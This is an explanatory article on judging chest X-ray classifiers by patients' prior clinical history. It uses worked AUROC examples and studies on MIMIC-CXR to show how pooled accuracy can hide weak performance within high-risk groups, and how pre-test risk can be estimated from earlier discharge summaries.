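# Evaluating medical imaging models by patients' clinical history as well as by demographic group

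## Chest X-ray classifiers, AUROC and what clinical context means

Medical imaging models estimate how likely a scan is to show a given finding, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung. Developers usually judge a model by one measure of accuracy over all the patients in a test set, and sometimes they also compute it separately by age, sex or race. A newer approach splits the test patients by what doctors knew about them before the scan, such as earlier diagnoses, current treatment, the reason for the scan and the place of care. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) is the fullest study of this kind, and it used notes from patients' earlier hospital stays to sort chest X-rays by prior risk.

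A chest X-ray classifier takes one or more images and gives each finding on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1. *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced a dataset of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford, set the list that most later work uses. Its 14 entries include pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), edema (fluid in the lung), atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Some entries are of other kinds, such as "lung opacity", which describes an appearance, and "support devices", which covers hardware such as tubes and pacemakers. Pneumonia is also on the list, and doctors normally diagnose it with the help of symptoms and blood tests, while an ordinary classifier has only the image.

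### How reports become labels

Training and testing a classifier both require images with known answers. Hand-labeling hundreds of thousands of X-rays would cost too much, so dataset builders use software to extract the answers from the reports that radiologists wrote during routine care. The CheXpert labeler, a set of hand-written rules, first searches a report for every phrase that refers to a finding, including abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax. It then uses the nearby words to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Finally, it merges the mentions into one label per finding, leaving the label blank if the report never mentions that finding.

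In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran this labeler and a similar one on the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. In the training portion, 15,769 studies were labeled positive for pneumonia, 24,205 negative and 17,789 uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the reports did not mention pneumonia.

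Researchers then have to decide what to do with the uncertain and blank labels. Wang and colleagues followed earlier practice and counted every label except an explicit positive as negative. By that rule, 15,431 of their 209,300 images (7.4%) are positive for pneumonia and 48,209 (23%) for pleural effusion. The proportions in their table are higher because they are ratios of positives to negatives. The negatives in such a test set include patients whose radiologist suspected pneumonia and could not rule it out. These patients may well be more common among people with a history of lung disease, which could affect any comparison by history.

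The labels also contain clear errors. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) reproduce the report of a patient with a history of lymphoma and a new fever, whose doctors wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist saw nothing to suggest it, but the labeler marked pneumonia as present. To measure such errors, a radiologist hand-labeled 687 reports for the MIMIC-CXR-JPG team. The labeler's search phrases caught 98.6% of the reports that mentioned pneumonia. CheXpert did much worse with hedged wording. It caught 56.5% of the reports that the radiologist had marked as uncertain about pneumonia, and only 40.7% of its "uncertain" labels were correct.

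In *Application of Med-PaLM 2 in the refinement of MIMIC-CXR labels*, Park, Sayres and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists review 1,378 labels on which CheXpert and a medical language model disagreed. CheXpert was right on 19% of them. This rate covers only disputed labels, so it is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole. On the 687 hand-labeled reports, they put agreement above 90% for most findings.

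Even when a report is processed correctly, its findings can differ from those on the image. For *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), one group of radiologists examined 1,000 chest X-rays while another labeled the matching reports. The report was normal but the image reading was abnormal in 239 cases, and the reverse was true in 194. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), Wei, Flanders and colleagues had three chest radiologists review each of 1,000 X-rays alongside labels that language models had extracted from the reports. In 61.9% of the studies, the majority did not fully agree with the labels. This is a harsh count because "agree mostly" counted as disagreement and the team had deliberately chosen many studies with several findings.

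According to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), one cause of these mismatches is that radiologists who label from reports can see the patient's clinical history, which biases them. The original reports are probably open to the same bias. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) notes that the hospital's radiologists had access to a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier imaging. Some of the statistical link between a patient's history and the label may therefore reflect how radiologists write reports rather than the condition of the patient's lungs.

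### Measuring a classifier on ten patients

Suppose a classifier scores ten patients for pleural effusion, and four of them have it. These are invented numbers.

| Patient | Score | Effusion | Patients without effusion who score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | yes | 6 |
| B | 0.81 | yes | 6 |
| C | 0.74 | no | |
| D | 0.66 | yes | 5 |
| E | 0.52 | no | |
| F | 0.45 | no | |
| G | 0.38 | yes | 3 |
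| H | 0.30 | no | |
| I | 0.17 | no | |
| J | 0.08 | no | |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the finding, here 40%. Turning scores into yes-or-no answers requires choosing a threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a patient. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags patients A to E. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the finding whom it flags, is three of four, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the finding whom it does not flag, is four of six, or 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes both false alarms, so specificity rises to 100%, but the classifier now misses D as well as G, so sensitivity falls to 50%.

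A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the finding (three of five, or 60%, at the threshold of 0.5). The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it (four of five, or 80%). Both depend heavily on prevalence. If 40 of 1,000 patients have an effusion, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 30 of the 40 but also 320 of the other 960, and the positive predictive value drops to about 9%.

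AUROC does away with the threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the finding above a randomly chosen patient without it. Four patients with an effusion and six without make 24 pairs. The last column of the table counts the pairs in the right order for each patient with an effusion, and the total is 6 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 20, so

AUROC = 20 / 24 ≈ 0.83.

A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1. The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, refers to a graph of sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under that curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. The pooled AUROC is the figure for all test patients together.

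AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a particular threshold is sensible. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anyone. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real system. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, they asked the language model GPT-5.4 whether X-rays showed pulmonary edema and how confident it was. Its confidence scores gave an AUROC of 0.836, but its yes-or-no answers had a sensitivity of 4.3%, meaning it identified about 32 of the 750 patients with edema.

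Halving the scores would also change their calibration, which is how well they match actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the patients with a score near 0.3 have the finding. Wang and colleagues measure calibration in two ways. To compute the adaptive calibration error, they sort patients by score into groups of equal size, take the gap in each group between the average score and the observed share with the finding, and average the gaps. Splitting the ten patients in the table into two groups of five gives gaps of 0.13 and 0.076, so the error is about 0.10. The Brier skill score compares the model's mean squared error with the error from giving every patient the prevalence as a score. For the ten patients, these errors are 0.169 and 0.24, so the skill score is 1 − 0.169/0.24, or about 0.30. A skill score of 0 would mean no improvement on the prevalence, and 1 would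 mean perfect prediction. Unlike the adaptive calibration error, the Brier skill score is also higher when the model better distinguishes patients with the finding from those without it.

### MIMIC-CXR and the hospital record

Evaluating a classifier by clinical history requires X-rays from patients whose history is recorded, and few public datasets provide this. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its creators identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. The dataset includes intensive-care patients, but Rafferty and colleagues are wrong to describe it as intensive-care data. About a third of the images come from portable machines, which staff typically use at the bedside of patients too ill to stand. Researchers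 can use the dataset for free after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*).

The patients' clinical history comes from a related database. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes records from the same hospital for 2008 to 2019, with diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and the discharge summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves. The two databases share patient numbers. To protect privacy, the curators shifted all dates, using a single offset for each patient so that the order of the patient's events is preserved. For any X-ray, a researcher can therefore find the patient's earlier discharge summaries.

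Wang and colleagues did this for every image, but they had to leave out patients with no earlier summary, so their results don't cover people new to the hospital. Making the link became easier in October 2026, when PhysioNet, the repository that hosts both databases, published a version with 146,333 chest X-rays already joined to hospital admissions.

### What counts as clinical context

A stratum is a group of test patients who share a stated property, and researchers evaluate the model on each stratum separately. In a demographic audit, the strata are defined by age, sex, race or a similar attribute, and the auditor compares measures such as AUROC and sensitivity between them. For example, Haupt and colleagues audited their language models by sex, and *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines models on both MIMIC-CXR and the Stanford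 data.

Clinical context is what the care team knows about a patient before anyone reads the image, such as past diagnoses, treatment, the reason for the scan and the place of care. Clinicians can use it to estimate the pre-test probability, which is the probability before the scan that the patient has a given finding. Someone with three earlier admissions for heart failure has a higher pre-test probability of edema than someone who came in with a broken wrist. It is usually clear whether something counts as clinical context, but a few facts are hard to classify.

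Age is a standard demographic attribute, but it is also part of a patient's clinical context because it changes the probability of many diseases. An auditor can split results by age to check whether a model works as well for old patients as for young ones, and a clinician can use the same split to check whether it works for patients who have many illnesses at once. A gap between age groups does not show whether the model does worse because patients are older or because they have more illnesses. Comparing patients of similar age with different histories can help distinguish these explanations.

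A chest drain, a tube that lets air or fluid out of the chest, is part of the patient's history if doctors inserted it before the X-ray, and it is also visible in the image. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which part of a model's apparent skill at finding pneumothorax came from patients who already had a drain. A drain recorded in notes from before the X-ray is context, while the same drain in the pixels is an image feature from which a model could infer that context. A drain that doctors inserted because of what the X-ray showed is not context for that X-ray. Wang and colleagues use only discharge summaries from earlier admissions, which is stricter than the definition requires. Their measure therefore excludes a drain from the current stay, even though every doctor on the ward would know about it.

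The make of the scanner is not clinical context, because it is a fact about equipment and no doctor would think a fracture more likely because of the manufacturer's name. It can still predict the label if the sicker patients are mostly scanned on one machine. In a hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues also cite, a model did no better than chance once the researchers had controlled for factors such as scanner type. An image feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut, and traces of the scanner can be one. Where the patient was treated, such as in intensive care, does count as clinical context, even when it determines which scanner was used.

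Researchers can use clinical context to split an evaluation or give it to the model as input. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) adds vital signs from the hospital record to the classifier's input, so two patients with identical images can get different scores if their vital signs differ. In a stratified evaluation, the researcher only sorts the test patients into groups before computing the measures, so patients with identical images keep identical scores, though they may fall in different groups. Researchers can also stratify the results of a model that takes the history as input. But such a model's score already contains some of what the doctor knows, so a doctor who combines it with the same history risks counting that history twice.

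## How a pooled AUROC can hide a weak group of patients

The pooled AUROC measures how often a model scores a patient with the finding above a patient without it, across all such pairs in the test set. Some pairs fall within one stratum of clinical history, and others span two. If the finding is much more common in one stratum, pairs that span strata can make up most of the total, and a model that gives that stratum higher scores will order most of them correctly. The pooled AUROC can then stay high even if the model struggles to tell apart patients with similar histories.

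### Sorting the pairs by stratum

Call patients with the finding positives and patients without it negatives. Let Pᵢ be the number of positives in stratum i, Nⱼ the number of negatives in stratum j, and P and N the totals. Of the P × N pairs, Pᵢ × Nⱼ join a positive from stratum i with a negative from stratum j. If the model orders a share Aᵢⱼ of those pairs correctly, adding up the correct pairs and dividing by the total gives

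pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Pᵢ × Nⱼ) / (P × N) × Aᵢⱼ.

The pooled AUROC is therefore an average weighted by the number of pairs. With three strata, it averages nine values, only three of which (those with i = j) are AUROCs within a stratum. Kallus and Zhou (2019) stated this formula for any number of groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) derived it again for credit and fraud models in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, and believed their version was the first formal one.

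Suppose a test set contains 1,000 low-risk patients, of whom 50 have the finding, and 1,000 high-risk patients, of whom 400 have it. These numbers and the AUROCs in the table are invented.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUROC | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Low risk | 47,500 | 6.8% | 0.90 | 42,750 |
| High risk | High risk | 240,000 | 34.4% | 0.75 | 180,000 |
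| High risk | Low risk | 380,000 | 54.5% | 0.95 | 361,000 |
| Low risk | High risk | 30,000 | 4.3% | 0.62 | 18,600 |
| All | All | 697,500 | 100% | 0.864 | 602,350 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.864, but the AUROC within the high-risk stratum, which contains eight out of nine positives, is only 0.75. More than half of the positive-negative pairs compare a high-risk positive with a low-risk negative, and the model ranks 95% of those correctly. If it did no better than chance within the high-risk stratum and the values for the other three kinds of pair stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.778.

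A model doesn't even need the image to do fairly well on this test. Imagine one that gives every high-risk patient a score of 1 and every low-risk patient a score of 0. It orders all 380,000 pairs in the third row correctly and all 30,000 in the fourth row wrongly. The other 287,500 pairs are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is

(380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500 ≈ 0.751.

Within each stratum, the model's AUROC is exactly 0.5, so a doctor who already knows a patient's stratum learns nothing from the score. With two strata, the pooled AUROC of such a model is ½ + ½ × (share of positives who are high-risk − share of negatives who are high-risk). Here those shares are 89% and 39%. The more unevenly the finding is spread across the strata, the more a model can raise its pooled AUROC by recognizing the stratum.

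The pooled AUROC also changes with the mix of patients. If each stratum had 225 positives and the four AUROCs in the table stayed the same, each row would hold a quarter of the pairs. The pooled AUROC would then drop from 0.864 to 0.805, although the model and the overall prevalence would be unchanged.

Some other measures, such as the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), are less prone to this problem. Sudjianto and Liu note that the pooled Brier score is an average of the strata's scores weighted by number of patients, so it always lies between the best and the worst of them. The pooled Brier skill score can fall outside that range. For example, a model might give every low-risk patient a probability of 0.05 and every high-risk patient 0.40, and have a skill of 0 in both strata when measured against each stratum's own prevalence. Its pooled skill score would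 still be about 0.18.

### Pooled values above every stratum

The pooled AUROC can even be higher than the AUROC in every group. Wang and colleagues divided their test X-rays into three groups by the risk they had estimated from earlier discharge summaries. For two of the 13 findings, the pooled value was higher than all three group values.

| Finding | Pooled | Lowest-risk quarter | Middle half | Highest-risk quarter |
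|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 0.7565 | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.695 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.8108 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.728 |

An average of the three group values cannot exceed the largest of them, so the pooled value's excess over the best group must come from pairs that cross groups. That excess is small, only about 0.002 for cardiomegaly. For lung lesion, the pooled value falls within the lowest-risk quarter's confidence interval, 0.668 to 0.794. The pooled values are more clearly above those for the highest-risk quarter, whose confidence intervals reach only 0.722 for lung lesion and 0.742 for cardiomegaly. The pooled value was higher than the highest-risk quarter's for all 13 findings.

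The model's false alarms suggest how the cross-group pairs raised the pooled AUROC. Wang and colleagues applied a global threshold, one score cut-off for every patient, set to give 95% specificity overall. Among patients without a lung lesion, the model flagged 1.9% of the lowest-risk quarter and 12.3% of the highest-risk quarter. For cardiomegaly, the figures were 0.7% and 15.4%. The model therefore tended to give high-risk patients higher scores even when they did not have the finding. This helps it rank high-risk positives above low-risk negatives, but not above high-risk negatives. The three groups are also broad enough that risk still varies within the highest-risk quarter, so differences in history may have raised even its AUROC of 0.695 for lung lesion.

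*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger gap for a model trained on chest X-rays from two hospitals. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The model had a pooled AUROC of 0.931, but its AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave a pooled AUROC of 0.861.

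The decomposition explains most of the difference. If the test sets had the same pneumonia rates as the full data, about 73% of the pairs matched a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. To reach 0.931 overall, the model must have ordered roughly 98% or more of those pairs correctly. It could probably do this by recognizing the hospital, since a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the test X-rays from each one.

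Some of the difference in prevalence may come from labeling. The software that Zech and colleagues used to label Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the NIH labels followed. A model can therefore raise its pooled AUROC by recognizing which site an image came from, even if patients at the two sites are equally ill.

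To isolate the effect of prevalence, the team also built artificial datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, a model trained and tested on the data had an AUROC of 0.739. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, a newly trained model reached 0.899. By the formula for two strata, ranking by hospital alone would give 0.50 in the first dataset and about 0.76 in the second. The increase reflects both a change in the pairs of patients being compared and a change in what the model learned. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, the model trained on the uneven dataset had a lower AUROC than the one trained on the balanced dataset (0.641 against 0.732), but both figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

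### Cross-group AUROC

Researchers can report the components of the pooled AUROC separately. Kallus and Zhou define xAUC as the probability that a random positive from one group scores above a random negative from another. In the worked example, the xAUC is 0.95 for high-risk positives against low-risk negatives and 0.62 for low-risk positives against high-risk negatives.

These values can reveal differences that a comparison of AUROCs within groups would miss. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from the Framingham heart study, and its AUROC was 0.768 for both men and women. But men with heart disease outranked women without it in 79.5% of pairs, while women with heart disease outranked men without it in 73.7%. The gap was larger for a model trained on data about criminal defendants, in which a higher score meant a lower predicted risk of reoffending. Its AUROC was 0.737 for Black defendants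 and 0.701 for white defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend outranked white defendants who did in only 60.4% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend outranked Black defendants who did in 81.3%.

Kallus and Zhou treat a large gap between the two xAUCs as a sign that a score may disadvantage one group. But some gap is expected when the groups are defined by clinical risk. If a model is well calibrated within each stratum of the worked example, its average score must be 0.05 for low-risk patients and 0.40 for high-risk patients. High-risk patients will then often score higher than low-risk patients, including some low-risk patients who have the finding.

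Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed similar measures for models that detect abusive online comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. For each group, they compute one AUROC using only its members, one comparing the group's negatives with everyone else's positives, and one comparing the group's positives with everyone else's negatives. For the high-risk patients in the worked example, these are 0.75, 0.62 and 0.95. A low value for the group's negatives suggests false positives at many thresholds, which fits the false alarms that Wang and colleagues found among high-risk patients. Reporting the values separately also prevents larger groups from hiding a small group's results. The 0.62 in the example covers only 4.3% of the pairs, so it barely affects the pooled AUROC.

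### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Another approach is to leave out the cross-stratum pairs and combine the rest into a single figure. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, developed a way of doing this. A covariate is any recorded property of a patient, such as age or prior risk. For each false-positive rate t, the method sets a separate threshold in every stratum so that a fraction t of that stratum's negatives test positive. The adjusted curve shows the share of all positives that these thresholds detect. If ROCₖ(t) is the sensitivity in stratum k at that false-positive rate, then

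adjusted ROC(t) = Σₖ (Pₖ / P) × ROCₖ(t).

The area under this curve is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative from the same stratum. To calculate it, a researcher finds the share of negatives in the same stratum who score below each positive, and then averages those shares over all positives. In the worked example the result is

(50 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.75) / 450 ≈ 0.767,

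compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.864.

Janes and Pepe use PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, to show why adjustment is needed. PSA levels rise with age, and men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it. The pooled ROC curve therefore overstates how well PSA distinguishes men with the cancer from men of the same age without it. They also warn that matching patients on a covariate does not replace adjusting for it, because an unadjusted ROC curve from a matched study is too low.

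Pooling can also make a test look worse than it is. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes a simulated marker that was equally accurate at two medical centers but had higher readings at one. When prevalence was 83% at that center and 36% at the other, the pooled curve overstated the marker's accuracy. When prevalence was 50% at both, the pooled curve fell below the curve that the two centers shared, because the difference in readings only added noise to comparisons between patients at different centers.

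In many datasets the effect is small. *Covariate-specific ROC curve analysis can accommodate differences between covariate subgroups* (Lee, van Es and colleagues, 2023) examined D-dimer, a blood test used to rule out clots in the lungs, in 21,621 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for patients under 50 and 0.84 for older patients. Adjusting for age, sex or clinical signs of a clot gave AUROCs close to the pooled value. Clots were about twice as common in the older group (18% against 9%), but this difference is modest compared with those in the hospital data. The published rates imply that ranking patients by age group alone would have given an AUROC of only about 0.58.

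The adjusted area is still an average across strata, so it can hide poor performance in a stratum with few positives. If the AUROC among low-risk patients in the worked example fell from 0.90 to 0.50, the adjusted area would fall only from 0.767 to 0.722. Janes and Pepe recommend the adjusted curve mainly as a summary, especially for studies too small to estimate a separate curve for each stratum.

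### When one ranking covers everyone

Cross-stratum pairs are worth keeping for some uses. Suppose a radiology department uses a model to decide which X-rays its radiologists should read first. The worklist contains patients with all kinds of histories, and the department wants those with the finding near the top. The evaluation should therefore reward ranking a high-risk positive ahead of a low-risk negative. Kallus and Zhou make a similar point about triage, where staff use scores to set priorities among many people. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) likewise argue that an average of AUROCs within groups suits rankings used only inside each group, while the pooled AUROC suits a common ranking across groups.

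Even for a shared worklist, the pooled AUROC does not show who has to wait. In the worked example, the average high-risk patient with the finding has about 198 patients without it ahead of them, while the average low-risk patient with the finding has 323. Of those 323, 228 are high-risk. The low-risk group has the better AUROC (0.90 against 0.75), but its patients with the finding rank lower in the shared list. Whether a group counts as weak therefore depends partly on how the hospital uses the scores.

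The mix of patients can also change which of two models looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues give an extreme example in which a score separates positives from negatives perfectly within each group but ranks everyone in one group above everyone in the other. If the two groups are equally large and have the same prevalence, the score's pooled AUROC is only 0.75. A score with an AUROC of 0.80 in each group and overall would have a higher pooled AUROC, despite being worse within both groups.

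They also found such reversals in real scores, though outside medicine. They compared 35 methods of estimating how likely a language model's answers were to be wrong, using 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another within all four tasks but lost to it on some mixture of them. Rescaling each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task removed all 66 reversals. But an X-ray model whose scores were rescaled this way could no longer move high-risk patients up a shared worklist.

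A hospital that has patients' histories on file can sort its worklist by risk without a model. In the worked example, this sorting gives an AUROC of 0.751, which is a fairer baseline for the model's pooled 0.864 than the 0.5 of random guessing. The pooled figure is even less useful if everyone on the list has a similar history, as may happen in an intensive care unit. If all the patients there are high-risk, the list contains no cross-stratum pairs, and the relevant AUROC is 0.75.

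## Estimating a patient's risk before the scan from earlier notes

To group patients by prior risk, researchers need an estimate, made before the scan, of how likely each patient is to have the finding. Hospital records rarely contain one. Wang and colleagues derived it from discharge summaries, in which doctors record why a patient came to the hospital, what they found and how they treated it. For each finding, the team trained a text classifier to predict from a patient's earlier summaries whether the label on a later X-ray would be positive, and used the classifier's output as the patient's pre-test probability.

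### From discharge summaries to risk groups

The team matched each X-ray with every discharge summary from the patient's earlier admissions and ignored all documents from the current one. Doctors write the summary of the current stay after seeing the X-ray, so including it could have revealed the answer.

They then randomly assigned 80% of the patients to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. The three sets contained 167,291, 21,239 and 20,770 images. Dividing by patient rather than by image kept each person's notes and X-rays in a single set, so a classifier could not do well on the test by recognizing patients from training.

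The team used language models to convert each patient's summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be similar for passages with similar content. They first removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"). They then cut each summary into pieces short enough for the model, embedded the pieces and averaged the results. Finally, they averaged the embeddings of each patient's summaries. This gives a summary from years ago the same weight as one from last month. It can also dilute an important event. If only one of ten summaries describes a collapsed lung, that summary makes up a tenth of the average.

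The team repeated this with six language models. Mistral-7B, BERT and RoBERTa are general-purpose models, while PubMedBERT, BioLinkBERT and ClinicalBERT learned from medical text. For each finding, the team tried ten standard types of classifier on each model's embeddings and compared the combinations by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training and validation patients into five groups, keeping all of a patient's data in the same group, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating until every group had served as the test. For each finding, they kept the combination with the highest average AUROC, which used Mistral's embeddings for 12 of the 13 findings.

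Many of these classifiers output a score that is not a probability. Platt scaling converts it with an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where s is the score and a and b are constants fitted to patients with known labels. If a is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so patients stay in the same order. The scaling therefore matters little for dividing patients into risk groups, but it does matter when Wang and colleagues use the probabilities to match or weight patients.

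For each finding, the team ranked the test images by pre-test probability and divided them into the bottom 25%, the middle 50% and the top 25%. The top and bottom groups each contain about 5,200 images. A patient can be in the top quarter for edema and the bottom quarter for fracture. These groups are relative, so patients in the top quarter may still have a low absolute risk.

### How well earlier notes predict later labels

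The table compares the embedding classifiers with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Wang and colleagues applied XGBoost to counts of each word in the notes.

| Finding | Share of images positive | AUROC from embeddings | AUROC from word counts | Brier skill score from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 3.1% | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.038 |
| Edema | 11.2% | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.079 |
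| Pleural effusion | 23.0% | 0.745 | 0.751 | 0.132 |
| Pneumothorax | 3.3% | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.033 |
| Cardiomegaly | 19.0% | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.075 |
| Fracture | 1.8% | 0.676 | 0.737 | −0.005 |
| Pneumonia | 7.4% | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.007 |

Earlier notes best predict findings that tend to persist or return, such as lung tumors or edema from heart failure. Pneumonia is usually a new infection, which is probably why earlier notes do little to predict it. Word counts gave a higher AUROC than embeddings for 8 of the 13 findings, perhaps because averaging the embeddings loses detail. The main risk groups are still based on the embeddings.

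The probabilities are well calibrated on average. The adaptive calibration error ranges from 0.002 to 0.026, so estimated and observed rates typically differ by less than three percentage points. But a classifier that gave every patient the prevalence would also have an error near zero. The Brier skill score is more informative here, because for perfectly calibrated probabilities

Brier skill score = variance of the probabilities / (prevalence × (1 − prevalence)).

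By this formula, the estimated risk of pneumonia averages 7.4%, with a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 15 points for pleural effusion. The skill score for fracture is slightly negative, so assigning every patient the prevalence of fracture as their risk would have been more accurate.

The risk groups for pneumonia must therefore have pneumonia rates that are close together. If the scores of patients with and without pneumonia follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.592 implies a pneumonia rate of about 5% in the lowest-risk quarter and 10% in the highest. The same calculation for effusion gives about 7% and 46%. If an image model performed equally well in all three pneumonia risk groups, that would be weak evidence that history doesn't matter.

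Wang and colleagues used simpler classifiers, based on word counts, to list the ten most important words for each finding. The list for lung lesion begins with "metastatic", "metastasis" and "metastases". Many of the other words refer to treatment. The list for edema includes furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, and its brand name Lasix, and the list for effusion includes "thoracentesis", the draining of fluid from around the lung with a needle. The list for support devices includes "transferred" and "osh", an abbreviation for "outside hospital", so the classifiers also use information about where patients received care.

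Some of the words are probably noise. The list for fracture contains "rib", "clavicle" and Velcade, a drug for a cancer that weakens bones, but also "completing", "18" and two times of day. The list for "pleural other", which includes thickening of the lung's lining, contains "hearing", "whipple" and the antidepressant paroxetine. These are two of the rarest findings, so chance patterns are more likely. The lists also don't show whether a word raises or lowers the estimated risk, and they come from different classifiers than the ones that defined the main risk groups.

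### Splitting patients by prior mention

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler split that needs no classifier. An X-ray has a prior mention if any of the patient's earlier summaries contains a term for the finding. They started from CheXpert's phrase lists and removed terms too broad for discharge summaries, such as "infection" for pneumonia. The phrases for pleural effusion are "effusion" and "pleural fluid". A doctor can easily check this grouping against a patient's chart, whereas a probability computed from an embedding is hard to explain.

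The split's weakness is that it ignores negation. The CheXpert labeler handles negation, but its sentence parser was too slow for long discharge summaries. The team therefore searched only for the phrases, so "no pneumothorax" counts as a mention of pneumothorax. In one of the team's own examples, a patient had come to the hospital with chest pain and vertigo, and the summary noted that a "chest x-ray showed no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". The text classifier estimated this patient's risk of effusion at 0.0003, but the phrase search would place the patient in the prior-mention group for both findings.

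The search also picks up unrelated conditions. "Edema" can refer to swollen legs, "effusion" to fluid around the heart or in a knee, and "fracture" to a broken hip.

We can estimate how common these mentions are from the team's results at the global threshold. The overall specificity of 95% is an average of the specificities with and without a mention, weighted by the number of negatives in each group. For edema, the specificities are 94.8% with a mention and 97.5% without, so about 93% of the X-rays without edema must have a prior mention of it. For effusion, they are 94.1% and 96.8%, so about two thirds of the X-rays without effusion must have a prior mention. The edema split therefore mostly separates a small group with unusual records from everyone else.

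False mentions probably hide some of the real difference between the two groups by making them more alike. They could also create a difference unrelated to the finding. Patients with many long summaries are more likely to have any given word in their records, so the group without mentions may consist partly of people who have had less hospital care.

The text classifiers are less vulnerable to this problem, although they don't handle negation well either. Standard stop-word lists often include "no", so removing those words may have turned "no pleural effusion" into "pleural effusion". But the classifiers learn from the labels how much each pattern predicts the finding, so a word that appears mostly in denials will have little influence on the estimate.

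### What the estimate leaves out

Earlier summaries contain nothing about why the patient needs an X-ray today. Jacenków, O'Neil and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Indication as Prior Knowledge for Multimodal Disease Classification in Chest Radiographs*, trained a language model on the reason for the scan, again using MIMIC-CXR and the CheXpert labels. Without any image, the model had an AUROC of 0.865 for pneumothorax and 0.689 for pneumonia, compared with 0.712 and 0.592 for the embeddings of earlier summaries. The summaries did better for lung lesion (0.765 against 0.699) and edema (0.751 against 0.707). The two studies used different patients and methods, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful. The figure for pneumothorax may be high partly because doctors often order X-rays to check on a collapsed lung they already know about.

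Researchers can get some of the missing information. *ICGF-CXRMate* (2026), for example, links MIMIC-CXR images to the patient's emergency department record, including triage data and medicines as well as the reason for the scan. Some of this information would not help much. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* reports an average AUROC over 26 labels of 0.580 for vital signs alone, compared with 0.745 for the reason for the scan.

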